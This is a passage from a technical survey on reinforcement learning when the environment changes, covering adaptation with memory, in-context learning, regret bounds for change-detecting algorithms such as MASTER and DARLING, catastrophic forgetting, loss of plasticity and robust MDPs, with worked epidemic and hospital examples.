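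The training environments therefore determine what the policy learns to use its memory for. If the simulator always has the same friction or the same infection rate, estimating that value does not improve the network's performance in training. Developers can make such estimates useful by drawing these hidden parameters at random for each run, a technique called domain randomisation. A policy with memory, unlike a memoryless one, can then infer the current run's parameters from its past observations. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique in robotics to Tobin and colleagues (2017) and Peng and colleagues (2018).

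Suppose infections grow by 20% a day without a lockdown. In half the simulated cities, a lockdown makes them fall by 5% a day, while in the other half many people ignore it and infections still grow by 10% a day. A recurrent policy can impose a lockdown and compare the counts before and after. After a week, infections have fallen by 30% in the first kind of city and nearly doubled in the second, so even noisy counts would usually show the difference. The policy can then ease the lockdown early in the first kind and add other measures in the second.

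Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy across many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey by Run and Ding (2026), traces the recurrent version to two papers from 2016, one of which named its method RL². In these systems, the weights stay fixed after training and only the memory changes. A second version, from 2017, instead trains starting weights that need only a few further updates to adapt to a new task.

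#### Rapid motor adaptation

Walking robots provided one of the best-known applications. Rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, splits the problem into two stages of training:

1. In a simulator with randomised friction, loads and motor strengths, one network compresses these hidden quantities into a short vector. The policy receives the vector along with the robot's sensor readings, and reinforcement learning trains both.
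2. A second network learns to predict the same vector from the robot's recent readings and commands. The simulator supplies the correct answers.

On the real robot, the second network's estimate replaces the true vector and changes as the robot walks. For example, if a leg slips more than expected for the command, the estimate can shift towards low friction and the policy adjusts its gait.

As in the tiger problem, when a policy is trained with the hidden quantities in its input, training does not reward actions that would reveal them. This matters little for walking, because every step provides information about the ground anyway.

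#### Does it matter how the policy uses the estimate?

In the reversed-control experiments described earlier, a recurrent policy performed as well as a simple policy that was given the true context. Benad and colleagues also tested methods that estimate the context explicitly. One network compresses the last few transitions into eight numbers, and a second uses them to predict how the machine will move next. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error, so the eight numbers have to capture how the machine responds to commands.

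When the policy received the summary as an extra input, it scored 0.72 on the tasks that required different ways of acting, about the same as the recurrent policy's 0.73. The full method instead uses the summary to generate some of the policy's weights, and it also changes how the first network processes its data. It scored 0.80, higher than policies that were given the true context, which scored 0.74 with the context as an extra input and 0.77 when the context generated some of the weights.

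Benad and colleagues' explanation is that reversed wiring requires the policy to multiply its commands by −1. A context that changes the network's weights can do this directly, but an extra input is only added to the other inputs, so the network has to learn to multiply. On tasks where one way of acting suited every context, the full method's advantage over the recurrent policy was much smaller (0.76 versus 0.73). The recurrent policy also had many more parameters than the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

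Because the context never changed during a run, these experiments show that a policy can identify hidden rules, but not that it can detect when those rules change. Benad and colleagues list rapidly shifting dynamics as a case in which their method's learned model may mislead the policy.

### Learning within the context window

In-context reinforcement learning means that a network with fixed weights, often a transformer, improves its decisions using the observations, actions and rewards in its context window. Run and Ding write the policy as π_θ(a | o, C), where C is the context and the parameters θ never change in use. They also apply the term to recurrent policies that adapt through their memory.

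Algorithm distillation is one way to train such a network. Developers record a learning algorithm's complete histories as it improves on many tasks, then train a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from the history so far. On a new task, the transformer can improve in a similar way as its own history grows. In a related method, the network learns from examples to pick good actions given a sample of past interactions.

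A network can have a long context without learning from it. To test whether it does learn, Run and Ding suggest giving it the same observation with two different histories. If the network uses its context, its action should change in the direction that the history supports, and the return should improve. A network that ignores its history may still do well on new tasks if one way of acting works for all of them.

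#### Why old context becomes misleading

In a fixed environment, every past transition is evidence about the same rules. A network trained only on fixed tasks can learn to treat its whole context this way. If the rules then change, it still uses the old transitions as evidence, which makes the new rules harder to infer.

The two regimes from the earlier example show how slow the correction can be. Bad weeks have a probability of 0.1 in regime 0 and 0.6 in regime 1. Suppose an agent starts with even odds, sees two bad weeks in twenty, and assumes that the regime never changes. It then puts the odds against regime 1 at about 60,000 to 1. If regime 1 now begins, an average week of new evidence roughly doubles the odds in its favour, so the agent takes about 15 weeks to get back to even odds. The delay grows with the time spent in regime 0, and after 40 weeks with the same share of bad ones it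 would be about 29 weeks.

An agent that allows for a 5% chance of a switch each week reacts much faster. Its belief in regime 1 never falls very low, and after a quiet period two bad weeks in a row raise it to about 78%. CUSUM's floor at zero has a similar effect. A network could learn to react like this if the rules sometimes changed partway through its training runs. Otherwise, training would not have rewarded it for discounting old evidence.

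Shortening the context is a simple remedy, but it discards information that may become useful again. Run and Ding define the value of an item in the context as the difference it makes to the expected return under the current rules:

value = E[Q with the item − Q without it]

The value of past observations depends on the kind of change, and it can be negative. After a change in the reward, the record of a very successful run may be the most misleading item in the context, because it shows in detail how to pursue the old goal. If the actions change meaning, even a good demonstration describes the wrong commands. But if an old regime returns, records from its last appearance may be more useful than last week's, as may have happened with the paediatrics interns in the Intern Health Study.

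Run and Ding therefore recommend two tests for any memory method, one that requires discarding old context and one that requires recovering it. A method that keeps only recent items can pass the first and fail the second, and one that keeps everything can do the reverse.

Delay makes stale context harder to avoid. If a new variant arrives in the city and admissions lag by ten days, every admission figure for the next ten days reflects the old variant. The policy can't detect the change from these figures, however well it handles its context, so its first decisions after the change will assume the old variant's behavior unless it gets newer information from another source.

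#### Measuring recovery

Many published evaluations would miss this failure. Run and Ding observe that these evaluations often test whether an agent does well on new tasks or improves with a longer context. If each new task starts with an empty context, old and new evidence never conflict. Average return can also hide the failure, because an agent that does badly after each change may earn enough reward in the long periods between changes to make up for it.

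One proposal is to measure recovery time and report it alongside dynamic regret. Recovery time is the time from a change until the agent's average return over a short window first reaches a chosen share, such as 90%, of what the best policy for the new rules would earn. Dynamic regret is the total reward lost compared with a policy that is always optimal for the current rules. According to the same proposal, the field has no shared standard for reporting such results, which makes it hard to compare how quickly different in-context methods recover.

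### Adapting without rewards

A recurrent or transformer policy has to learn during training how to use its history to choose better actions. If it makes a wrong inference from that history after deployment, nothing explicitly corrects it. Some recent methods add a correction based on a signal that is available after deployment even when rewards are not.

#### Correcting the belief from prediction errors

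*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOUT, a method for robot arms that uses the difference between what the robot expected and what happened. SCOUT's policy shares a vector q with a second network that predicts the outcome of each action. The vector represents hidden properties such as an object's centre of mass. It works like a belief but doesn't contain explicit probabilities.

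After each attempt, the method measures the average prediction error over all attempts so far,

L(q) = (1/T) Σ_t ‖predicted outcome(q, a_t, o_t) − actual outcome_t‖²

and changes q in small steps that reduce it. All the network weights stay fixed. The policy then chooses its next action using the new q. In training, the researchers let the method adjust q after a mixture of good and deliberately random actions, then updated the weights so that the adjusted q led to the correct next action. The system thus learns to make its corrections useful to the policy, not merely to predict well.

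The outcome of an action can contain more information than the reward. If a robot lifts an uneven bar at the wrong point, the reward shows only that the lift failed, while the bar's tilt shows which way to move the grip and roughly how far.

The researchers compared SCOUT with a policy that did not adapt and with one that received a record of past attempts but did not correct itself from prediction errors. The table gives the average number of attempts before success in simulation:

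| Task | No adaptation | Record of past attempts | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a brick | 6.39 | 3.92 | 3.37 |
| Push an uneven bar | 7.95 | 4.65 | 4.14 |
| Pick up an uneven bar | 4.96 | 3.36 | 2.83 |
| Open a box | 2.41 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Turn a tap | 2.22 | 1.61 | 1.54 |

Most of the improvement came from having a record, and correcting the belief added a smaller gain. The correction mattered more on doors that look alike but open in different ways, where the history can include up to 20 steps. The policy that did not adapt opened 61% of these doors, and the policy with a record opened 68%. SCOUT opened 83% with one adjustment of q per step and 97% with five. The five adjustments took about a twentieth of a second.

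SCOUT also worked on a real bar after training only in simulation. It needed 1.8 to 2.7 attempts on average to pick up the bar, depending on where the bar's weight was, compared with 3.0 to 3.6 without adaptation. Each average comes from only ten trials.

Performance fell when the hidden property took values missing from training. The researchers divided its range into five segments and trained on the first, third and fifth. For picking up the bar, the average rose from 2.25 attempts on the training segments to 4.56 on the other two, close to the 4.96 of the policy that did not adapt. For sliding the brick, the average barely changed, from 3.14 to 3.36. Training across a wide range therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will handle every value within it.

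These tests kept the hidden property fixed while the robot made its attempts. The error formula counts every past attempt equally, so stale context could affect SCOUT too. If the bar's weight shifted after ten attempts, the first attempt afterwards would make up only one eleventh of the average. Counting older attempts less might fix this, but it would make the estimate noisier when nothing has changed.

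#### Using the critic as a guide

TEMPO, a method by Alfarra and colleagues, adjusts the policy while the robot walks, using the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training. It keeps the critic frozen and stores observations for which the critic predicts low rewards. Every 128 steps, it samples these observations and changes the policy's weights slightly to raise the critic's estimates for the new actions.

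The critic was also not trained on the new conditions, so it may assign a high value, with little uncertainty, to an action that fails. TEMPO tries to limit this by favouring actions whose estimated value is both high and uncertain. In simulations of a four-legged robot carrying an extra load on slippery or rocky ground, average reward was 11.2 without adaptation, 12.5 when maximising the critic's estimate alone, and 14.1 with TEMPO.

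The researchers also attached weights to the legs of a real robot and let it adapt for four minutes. Its average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7, where 150 is perfect. They had trained their policies on flat ground without domain randomisation, which left more room for improvement than training for varied conditions would have. But TEMPO also improved a policy that already used rapid motor adaptation, adding to the gain from that policy's own adaptation.

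One experiment with TEMPO made conditions in the simulator harder in steps. After each step, TEMPO recovered faster and reached a higher level of performance than maximising the critic's estimate did. When the ground became flat and normal again, the adapted policy immediately did as well as the original. This is encouraging evidence about recovery, but every change before the return to normal was in the same direction, and none required the opposite response, as reversed controls would.

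Neither method can detect a change in the goal. SCOUT's predictions would remain correct, and TEMPO's critic would keep steering the policy towards the old reward. Both also depend on frequent feedback. The real robot took about 12,000 control steps in its four minutes of adaptation, and a city that makes one decision a week would need about 230 years to make that many decisions.

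## How can a policy keep learning in a world that keeps changing?

Unlike SCOUT and TEMPO, a policy that keeps training on the rewards it collects in use can respond to a new goal. However, some of its older data describe rules that no longer hold. The simplest remedy is a sliding window, where the policy learns only from the last w days of data.

### How long should the window be?

Suppose a city tests n randomly chosen people a day. The infection rate is now p and has been falling by d a day. The government estimates p by averaging the last w days of results. Those results are about w/2 days old on average, so the estimate is too high by about dw/2. A shorter window reduces this staleness but contains fewer tests, so chance affects the estimate more. With nw tests, the variance due to chance is p(1 − p)/(nw), and the average squared error is about

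(dw/2)² + p(1 − p)/(nw)

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best window:

w³ = 2p(1 − p) / (nd²)

With p = 0.002, n = 100 and d = 0.0001, the best window is about 16 days. The table gives the errors in percentage points, for a true rate of 0.2%:

| Window | Error from staleness | Typical error from chance | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
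| 7 days | 0.035 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 16 days | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 30 days | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Even the best window leaves a large error, because 1,600 tests find only a few infections at this rate. If the rate falls ten times as fast, the best window shrinks to about 3.4 days and the typical error rises to 0.30 points, which is more than the rate itself. Testing eight times as many people halves both the best window and the error. These figures are rough because the formula calculates the noise as if p had stayed at today's value throughout the window.

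The government can't apply the formula directly, because it doesn't know the drift, d. It would have to estimate d from the same test results, and d may have changed by the time they show it clearly.

A window also adapts slowly to sudden changes. If a variant doubles the infection rate overnight, a 16-day window still contains old results 15 days later. With a detector such as CUSUM, the government can discard all the old results as soon as the detector raises an alarm.

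### Regret and the variation budget

Theorists usually judge a continual learner by its dynamic regret. Let f_t(π) be the expected reward of policy π under the rules at time t, and f*_t the highest expected reward that any policy could get. A learner that uses policy π_t at time t has, over T steps, a dynamic regret of

Σ_t [f*_t − f_t(π_t)]

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this cannot exceed T. A useful guarantee must therefore grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

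How slowly regret can grow depends on how much the world changes. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, measure this in two ways. L is the number of regimes, and Δ adds up the largest change in any policy's expected reward from each step to the next:

Δ = Σ_t max_π |f_{t+1}(π) − f_t(π)|

A variation budget limits Δ, the total size of the changes. A single jump of 0.5 and 500 small drifts of 0.001 both give Δ = 0.5, but the jump creates two regimes and the drifts create 501. Other researchers add up changes in the reward function and transition probabilities instead.

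#### Windows in an MDP

Using a window takes more care in an MDP than in the testing example. The UCRL2 algorithm estimates the rules from data, then plans for the most favourable rules that the data still allow. *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that if UCRL2 uses only the last W steps, it can mix transitions from different periods into a model that fits none of them. In that model, getting from one state to another may take about W steps, even if it took only a few under every set of rules that actually applied.

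*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) uses confidence widening, which makes the algorithm consider a wider range of rules than the data alone would suggest. The paper combines this with a sliding window and proves a regret bound for known variation budgets. For unknown budgets, it proposes a second algorithm, BORL, which has a weaker bound in Wei and Luo's comparison.

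Wei and Luo's own method, MASTER, improves on both. The table leaves out logarithms and all constants, including the size of the problem. The last column assumes a million steps, ten regimes and Δ = 1:

| Method | Needs to know | Regret grows as | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window with confidence widening | Δ | Δ^(1/4) T^(3/4) + √T | 32,600 |
| BORL | Nothing about the changes | Δ^(1/4) T^(3/4) + T^(3/4) | 63,200 |
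| MASTER | The largest diameter | The smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T | 3,200 |

The diameter is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to travel between the two states that are farthest apart. MASTER needs this number only when the run never resets, as in the setting of the other two methods. When each episode starts afresh, MASTER gets the same rate without it.

### How does MASTER decide when to restart?

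MASTER takes an algorithm designed for fixed rules and restarts it when the rules seem to have changed. A learner that has settled on one action can miss improvements in the others, so MASTER runs fresh copies of the learner at random times:

1. It divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on.
2. In each block, one copy covers the whole block, and shorter copies start at random points. If the learner's average regret falls as 1/√t, a block of 1,024 steps contains on average two copies that last 256 steps, four that last 64 and eight that last 16.
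3. At every step, the shortest copy scheduled for that step chooses the action and learns from the result. Longer copies pause and resume later.
4. After every step, MASTER runs its tests. If a test fails, MASTER discards everything and starts again with a block of one step.

Both tests use an optimistic estimate that the learner produces at each step. While the rules stay fixed, this estimate should be at least as high as the reward of the best policy. The first test checks whether a copy that has just finished earned an average reward well above the lowest estimate so far in the block. If it did, some policy must have improved. The second test checks whether rewards over the whole block have fallen far below the estimates, in which case the old policy has probably become worse. Short copies detect large changes quickly, and long copies can detect smaller ones.

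### When the world never settles

If the world keeps changing at the same average rate, both Δ and L grow in proportion to T. Suppose the rules drift by c per step, so that Δ = cT. MASTER's bound of Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) then becomes c^(1/3) T, and the window's bound becomes c^(1/4) T. Both are proportional to T, so they no longer guarantee that the loss per step will shrink. For c = 0.001, the bounds on the loss per step are 0.10 and 0.18, ignoring constants, however long the policy runs.

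A better algorithm could not restore that promise. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that every algorithm has a regret of at least the order of Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) on some problem. Leaving out the size of the problem, their argument works like this. Imagine that nature picks new rules every N steps. The learner has to start again each time and loses about √N, so over T/N periods it loses T/√N. New rules that differ from the old ones by only about 1/√N are enough to cause this loss, which makes the total change about

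Δ = (T/N) × (1/√N) = T / N^(3/2)

Solving for N and substituting it into T/√N gives Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3). In the city's tests, the error with the best window also grows with the cube root of the drift.

A constant loss per step may be acceptable if the drift is slow. But a government that faces new variants at a steady rate shouldn't expect its policy to keep getting closer to the best one.

### Do the guarantees apply to runs of practical length?

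The constants missing from the table matter a great deal. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, put them back. For a copy that lasts the whole run, MASTER's first test raises an alarm only if the difference between the average reward and the optimistic estimate reaches at least

54 (log₂ T + 1) log(T/δ) / √T

where δ is the accepted probability of error. For a million steps, this is at least 15.6 even with δ close to 1. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference can't exceed 1. The second test has a third of this threshold, or 5.2, which is also out of reach.

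Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that a run must last at least 1.24 billion steps before both tests can work. At one decision per second, that takes 39 years. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for bandits, the minimum is 143 billion steps, even with only two actions. The full regret bound is also larger than the run length T for runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, so it is uninformative for them.

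They confirmed this in simulated bandit problems with five actions and 100,000 steps. They simulated each setting 4,000 times, and MASTER never declared a change. In the problems with changes of varied sizes, it did about as well as a learner that restarted at random, every 20 steps on average. A learner that used a generalised likelihood ratio test had lower regret. With ten changes of varied sizes, it declared 8.3 on average, but only 1.2 out of ten in a harder version where the worst action became the best by a small margin.

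Learners that used this test without forced exploration got the best results. In these problems, the reward lost by trying neglected actions seems to have outweighed the benefit.

#### DARLING

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) found in *DARLING* that the problem is worse in MDPs, where MASTER would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes before it could detect anything. They also describe the error in MASTER's published proof. The proof calculates the probability that a new copy starts at a given time, conditional on the current block still running. But a block can end early because of what earlier copies found, so this condition changes the probabilities. They doubt the proof has an easy fix.

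Their own method, DARLING, also restarts a learner designed for fixed rules, but it tests for changes in the rules directly. At regular intervals, it runs a probing episode in which it takes only random actions. It records the reward and the next state for each combination of state, action and step, and a detector checks each record for a shift in its average. The learner never trains on the probing data. When the detector finds a shift, DARLING resets the learner and clears the records.

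With S states, A actions, H steps per episode, T episodes and N changes, its regret grows as

√(SAH³NT)

apart from logarithms. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. The guarantee depends on two assumptions. Random actions must have some minimum chance of reaching every state at every step, and the changes must be far enough apart for DARLING to collect the observations it needs. An epidemic would probably violate the first assumption, since random closures are unlikely to produce every possible level of infection on every day.

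The tests of DARLING covered ten benchmark problems with 50,000 episodes each and up to 659 sudden changes on average. DARLING collected more reward than every competing method in all the settings with sudden changes, and also did well under gradual drift. Almost all these tests violated the theorem's assumptions, so the method can work when they don't hold.

Detecting changes may not explain this success. The paper sets the share of probing episodes to √(kSAH) / (2√T log² T), where k − 1 is the number of restarts so far. For a hypothetical problem with ten states (S), three actions (A), 20 steps per episode (H) and 50,000 episodes (T), this gives about 23 probing episodes. Even if they all start in the same state, DARLING would try each action there only about eight times. With the detection threshold from the experiments, it needs at least 14 observations to detect even a complete switch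 in reward from 0 to 1, so it would hardly ever restart.

The benchmark problems may be larger than this example and so require more probing. But in the fastest-changing settings the rules lasted only 76 episodes on average, which leaves little time to collect 14 observations. Some of DARLING's advantage may therefore come from the learners inside it, which are among the best available for fixed rules.

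### The cost of exploring on real people

Regret weights all losses equally, so an algorithm can meet a regret guarantee despite a long period of poor rewards, as long as its average loss eventually shrinks. In a hospital, those rewards are patient outcomes. A DARLING probing episode would choose every treatment in a patient's stay at random.

In the survival example, treatment raises average survival by 12.5 percentage points, so deciding by coin flip loses half of that gain. Randomising one patient in 20 and treating the rest therefore leads to about three more deaths per 1,000 patients than treating everyone.

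The hospital might accept this if it found out quickly when the treatment stopped working. After medical practice changed in the example, treatment lowered survival by two percentage points. Detecting a difference that small takes about 5,700 patients per group, at 5% significance and 80% power. If the hospital randomises one patient in 20 and treats the rest, it needs about 226,000 patients to detect the difference, and the treatment causes about 4,400 deaths in that time. A trial that randomised every patient would need only 11,300 patients, and the treatment would cause about 110 deaths.

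When the hospital has good reason to suspect a change, a short, concentrated trial is therefore much safer than continuous exploration at a low rate. Without such a reason, the hospital would have to keep repeating the trial. Exploration is easier to justify when it only uses up a resource, as with the exploratory tests in Greece's system for travellers.

After an alarm, MASTER and DARLING both discard what the learner has learned, so a false alarm would make a hospital's policy relearn from scratch which treatments are dangerous. The hospital could restart from its current guidelines instead, but the regret bounds don't cover that.

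### Late and missing feedback

A learner has to wait for results, which makes its data older. If test results in the window example take ten days, the data are on average w/2 + 10 days old. The extra delay makes old data more harmful, so the best window falls from 16 to about 11 days. The government then has less data, which is still older on average than it would be without the delay, and the typical error rises from 0.14 to 0.21 points.

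Cursor Tab avoids most of this delay, but a hospital that rewards its policy for 90-day survival can only train it on treatments given at least three months earlier. Using blood pressure as the reward would provide feedback sooner, but it can favour the wrong treatments, as Komorowski and colleagues warned.

Missing feedback can bias a policy even if the feedback it receives is accurate. Suppose a hospital loses contact with some patients after they go home and records them as survivors. Treatments that send patients home sooner will then seem to save more lives than they do. A policy that keeps learning will choose those treatments more often, which produces more missing outcomes and makes the treatments look even better. A frozen policy would not get worse in this way.

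### Overwriting old skills

When a neural network trains on new data, it can lose what it learned from old data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even if the network has enough capacity for both.

Suppose a model predicts weekly hospital admissions as w₁ + w₂c, where c is 1 in cold weeks and 0 in warm weeks. Actual admissions are 10 in cold weeks and 2 in warm weeks. The model starts with both weights at zero and trains through the winter. Each error changes the two weights equally, so both end up at 5, and the prediction of 10 is correct. In summer only w₁ affects the prediction, so training lowers it to 2. When winter returns, the model predicts 2 + 5 = 7 admissions instead of 10, even though nothing about winter has changed. Weights of 2 and 8 would have fitted both seasons.

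Developers can prevent this with replay, which mixes stored winter data into the summer training. In this example, replay leads the model to the weights 2 and 8. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, instead penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. This avoids storing the old data, but it can make the model wrong in both seasons. If the penalty in the example is as strong as the pull of the summer data, w₁ stops at 3.5, and the model predicts 3.5 admissions in summer and 8.5 in winter.

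Replay conflicts with the sliding window because it keeps winter data that the window would discard. Like old items in a context window, this data can help or harm the policy. It is useful if next winter is similar, but harmful if a new vaccine has cut admissions.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for a long time can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They built a sequence of 2,000 tasks from ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 categories. In each task, they trained the network to distinguish two categories using 1,200 pictures, then tested it on 200 others. The categories came in random order, so later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones.

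In one setting, a network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. These figures measure accuracy on the task the network had just learned, so forgetting earlier tasks can't explain the decline.

One cause is that some units in the network stop working. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input becomes negative for every picture, small changes to its weights no longer affect the output, so training can't revive it. Even if only 0.1% of the working units died in each task, about 86% would be dead after 2,000 tasks if none recovered. The researchers also found that weights grew very large and units became less varied.

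They saw a similar decline in reinforcement learning, where a simulated four-legged robot had to keep walking while the friction of the ground changed every two million steps. Standard PPO did worse and worse as the changes continued. Wibowo and colleagues made only one change per run in their grid, so their results can't show whether the learners that recovered well would also have recovered from the hundredth change.

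The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit is and occasionally replaces one of the least useful units with a new one that has random incoming weights. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's output. The method also protects the new unit from replacement until it has had time to learn. This maintained plasticity through all 2,000 ImageNet tasks. It also helped in the walking task, particularly when combined with a penalty on large weights.

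*Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2025) compared resetting individual weights with resetting whole units. Resetting weights worked better in small networks and in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer. The two methods worked equally well in larger networks without layer normalisation.

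These methods keep a network able to learn, but they don't necessarily preserve what it has already learned. A unit that matters only in winter can seem useless after a long summer, so a method that scores units by their recent usefulness may replace it just before winter returns.

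## How can a policy be protected against changes it cannot identify in time?

Even a network that can still learn needs data from after a change, and it must keep making decisions while those data come in. Designers can prepare for this period by choosing a policy that performs acceptably under many possible changes. They can also add safeguards, such as limits on the policy's actions or a fallback to a simple, trusted policy or a human decision-maker when people no longer trust the learned policy.

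Suppose action A pays 10 in a normal week and 0 in a week with a shock, while action B pays 7 and 6. The worst payoff is 0 for A and 6 for B, so a designer who wants the best worst case chooses B. If p is the probability of a shock, A pays 10(1 − p) on average and B pays 7 − p. A is therefore better on average when

10(1 − p) > 7 − p, or p < 1/3

The worst-case choice depends on which shocks the designer includes. If the designer adds a second kind of shock, under which A yields 4 and B yields −1, B's worst payoff becomes −1 and A's is still 0. The worst-case choice is then A, although only the designer's list of shocks has changed.

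### Planning for the worst case

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, applied this reasoning to MDPs. A robust MDP replaces the single transition rule P with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which Grand-Clément describes as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. A policy's robust value is its lowest expected return over the set:

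J_robust(π) = min_{P ∈ 𝒫} E_{π, P} [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The designer looks for the policy with the highest robust value. If each state and action has its own set 𝒫(s, a), the best achievable value satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ_s′ p(s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

This adds one step to the ordinary Bellman equation. Before picking the action with the highest value, it calculates each action's value using the transition probabilities that make that value lowest.

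The equation requires an assumption called rectangularity. An imagined opponent, usually called nature, picks the worst rules in the set. Under rectangularity, nature chooses separately for every state and action, and its choice at one step does not restrict later ones.

Iyengar proves that a deterministic memoryless policy is then optimal, as in an ordinary MDP. The computation also remains manageable. In tests with 500 states and ten actions, the robust and ordinary calculations each took about 150 rounds, but the robust one took a little under twice as long. With 2,000 states it took nearly five times as long.

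### Drawing the set from data

Iyengar builds the uncertainty set from past records. If the records contain n examples of a state and action, and p̂ gives the observed frequencies of the next states, the set contains every p for which

Σ_s′ p(s′) log[p(s′) / p̂(s′)] ≤ c / 2n

The left side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The constant c depends on the number of possible next states and the chosen confidence level. For two next states and 95% confidence, it is 3.84.

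Suppose shocks occurred in 4 of the past 20 weeks. The set then includes shock probabilities up to about 39%. At that limit, A's average reward is 6.1 and B's is 6.6, so the robust choice is B. If shocks occurred in 20 of the past 100 weeks, the observed frequency is still 20%, but the upper limit is about 28%. At that limit, A's average reward is 7.2 and B's is 6.7, so the robust choice is A.

With 1,000 weeks of records, the set shrinks to between about 18% and 23%. The narrower set is reasonable if the rules stay fixed, as Iyengar assumes when building it. But if a new regime brings shocks in 60% of weeks, A's average reward is 4 and B's is 6.4. The designer with 1,000 weeks of records, who would have chosen A, then does worse than the designer with 20, who would have chosen B. A confidence set protects against errors in estimating the old rules, so a designer who also wants protection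 against new rules has to widen it by judgement.

Iyengar tested such sets on three randomly generated problems in which the agent had to decide when to stop and collect a reward. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy if the estimated rules were correct, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. The two policies differed in only a few states, which may explain why the robust policy gave up so little reward. Because the robust policy optimises the worst case, it was bound to do better there, so only the size of that gain is informative. Iyengar calls the experiments preliminary.

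Nilim and El Ghaoui found a similar benefit in a path-planning problem. Their robust strategy had a much better worst-case expected travel time, even when they made only a rough guess at the level of uncertainty.

### Why rectangularity can be too cautious

Iyengar illustrates the problem with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, so the chance of drawing red is one third. The other 60 are blue or green in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour.

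Under rectangularity, nature can change the mix between the two stages. To minimize the chance of red, it first makes all 60 unknown balls green, so the chance that the ball is not green is one third. It then makes all 60 blue, so the chance that a ball known not to be green is red is also one third. The calculated worst-case chance of red is therefore one ninth, which no real urn of this kind could produce.

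Something similar happens when conditions last for many steps. In the example with A and B, suppose a policy acts for 20 weeks. One option is to start with B, switch to A after a payoff of 7, and return to B for good after a payoff of 0:

| Policy | Normal for all 20 weeks | Shock for all 20 weeks | Worst case if nature chooses every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 140 | 120 | 120 |
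| Switches between B and A | 197 | 120 | 115 |

If conditions stay the same for all 20 weeks, the switching policy ties for the best worst case, and when there is no shock it scores 57 points more than always choosing B. If conditions can change every week, always choosing B has the best worst case, by 5 points. A designer who strictly follows the worst-case rule would then give up 57 points when there is no shock to gain 5 in the worst case.

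Rectangularity removes the benefit of learning about the environment's rules, because nature can change them before the policy uses what it has learned. Iyengar shows that this adds no caution if the designer considers only policies that choose actions from the current state alone, in the same way at every step. For such a policy, the worst case is the same whether nature chooses afresh each time or must always make the same choice for a given state and action. The excess caution therefore comes from preventing the policy from benefiting from memory.

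The assumption is more reasonable when conditions can change between visits to the same state. Iyengar compares road traffic with data networks. Traffic may well have changed by the time a driver returns to the same junction, so it makes sense to treat the two visits as independent. Data can return to the same point in a network before conditions change, so the assumption fits less well there. Most shocks in an epidemic are more like the second case, since a new variant does not come and go from one day to the next. Lecarpentier and Rachelson's limit on how far the rules can move per unit of time is one way to exclude such rapid changes.

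### Preparing for several hidden models

In a robust POMDP, the agent doesn't know the state or which set of rules applies. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) study the case where several experts propose different models and the designer wants one policy that does well even under the least favourable model. They show that this problem is a special case of a POMDP with a set of possible starting beliefs. The designer can add the identity of the correct model to the hidden state, as in a hidden-mode MDP, and then optimise the policy for its worst starting belief, without having to assign a probability to each expert's model.

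Bovy and colleagues give exact and approximate algorithms for finding such policies. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) proves that the problem remains in PSPACE for runs of a fixed length, so considering several models doesn't put it in a harder complexity class than ordinary POMDP planning.

#### Training against the worst model

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for much larger sets of models. In its introductory example, an agent must cross a small grid without hitting an obstacle that may be in any of three locations. The agent can't see its own position, only whether the obstacle is in its current row, and wind sometimes blows it south. A policy designed for one location hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other two. The robust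 policy has at most about a 2% chance of hitting it in any of the three, and uses a memory with only two settings to locate the obstacle.

The method, RFPG, repeats two steps until time runs out:

1. It finds the model in which the current policy does worst.
2. It makes ten small changes to the policy that improve its performance in that model.

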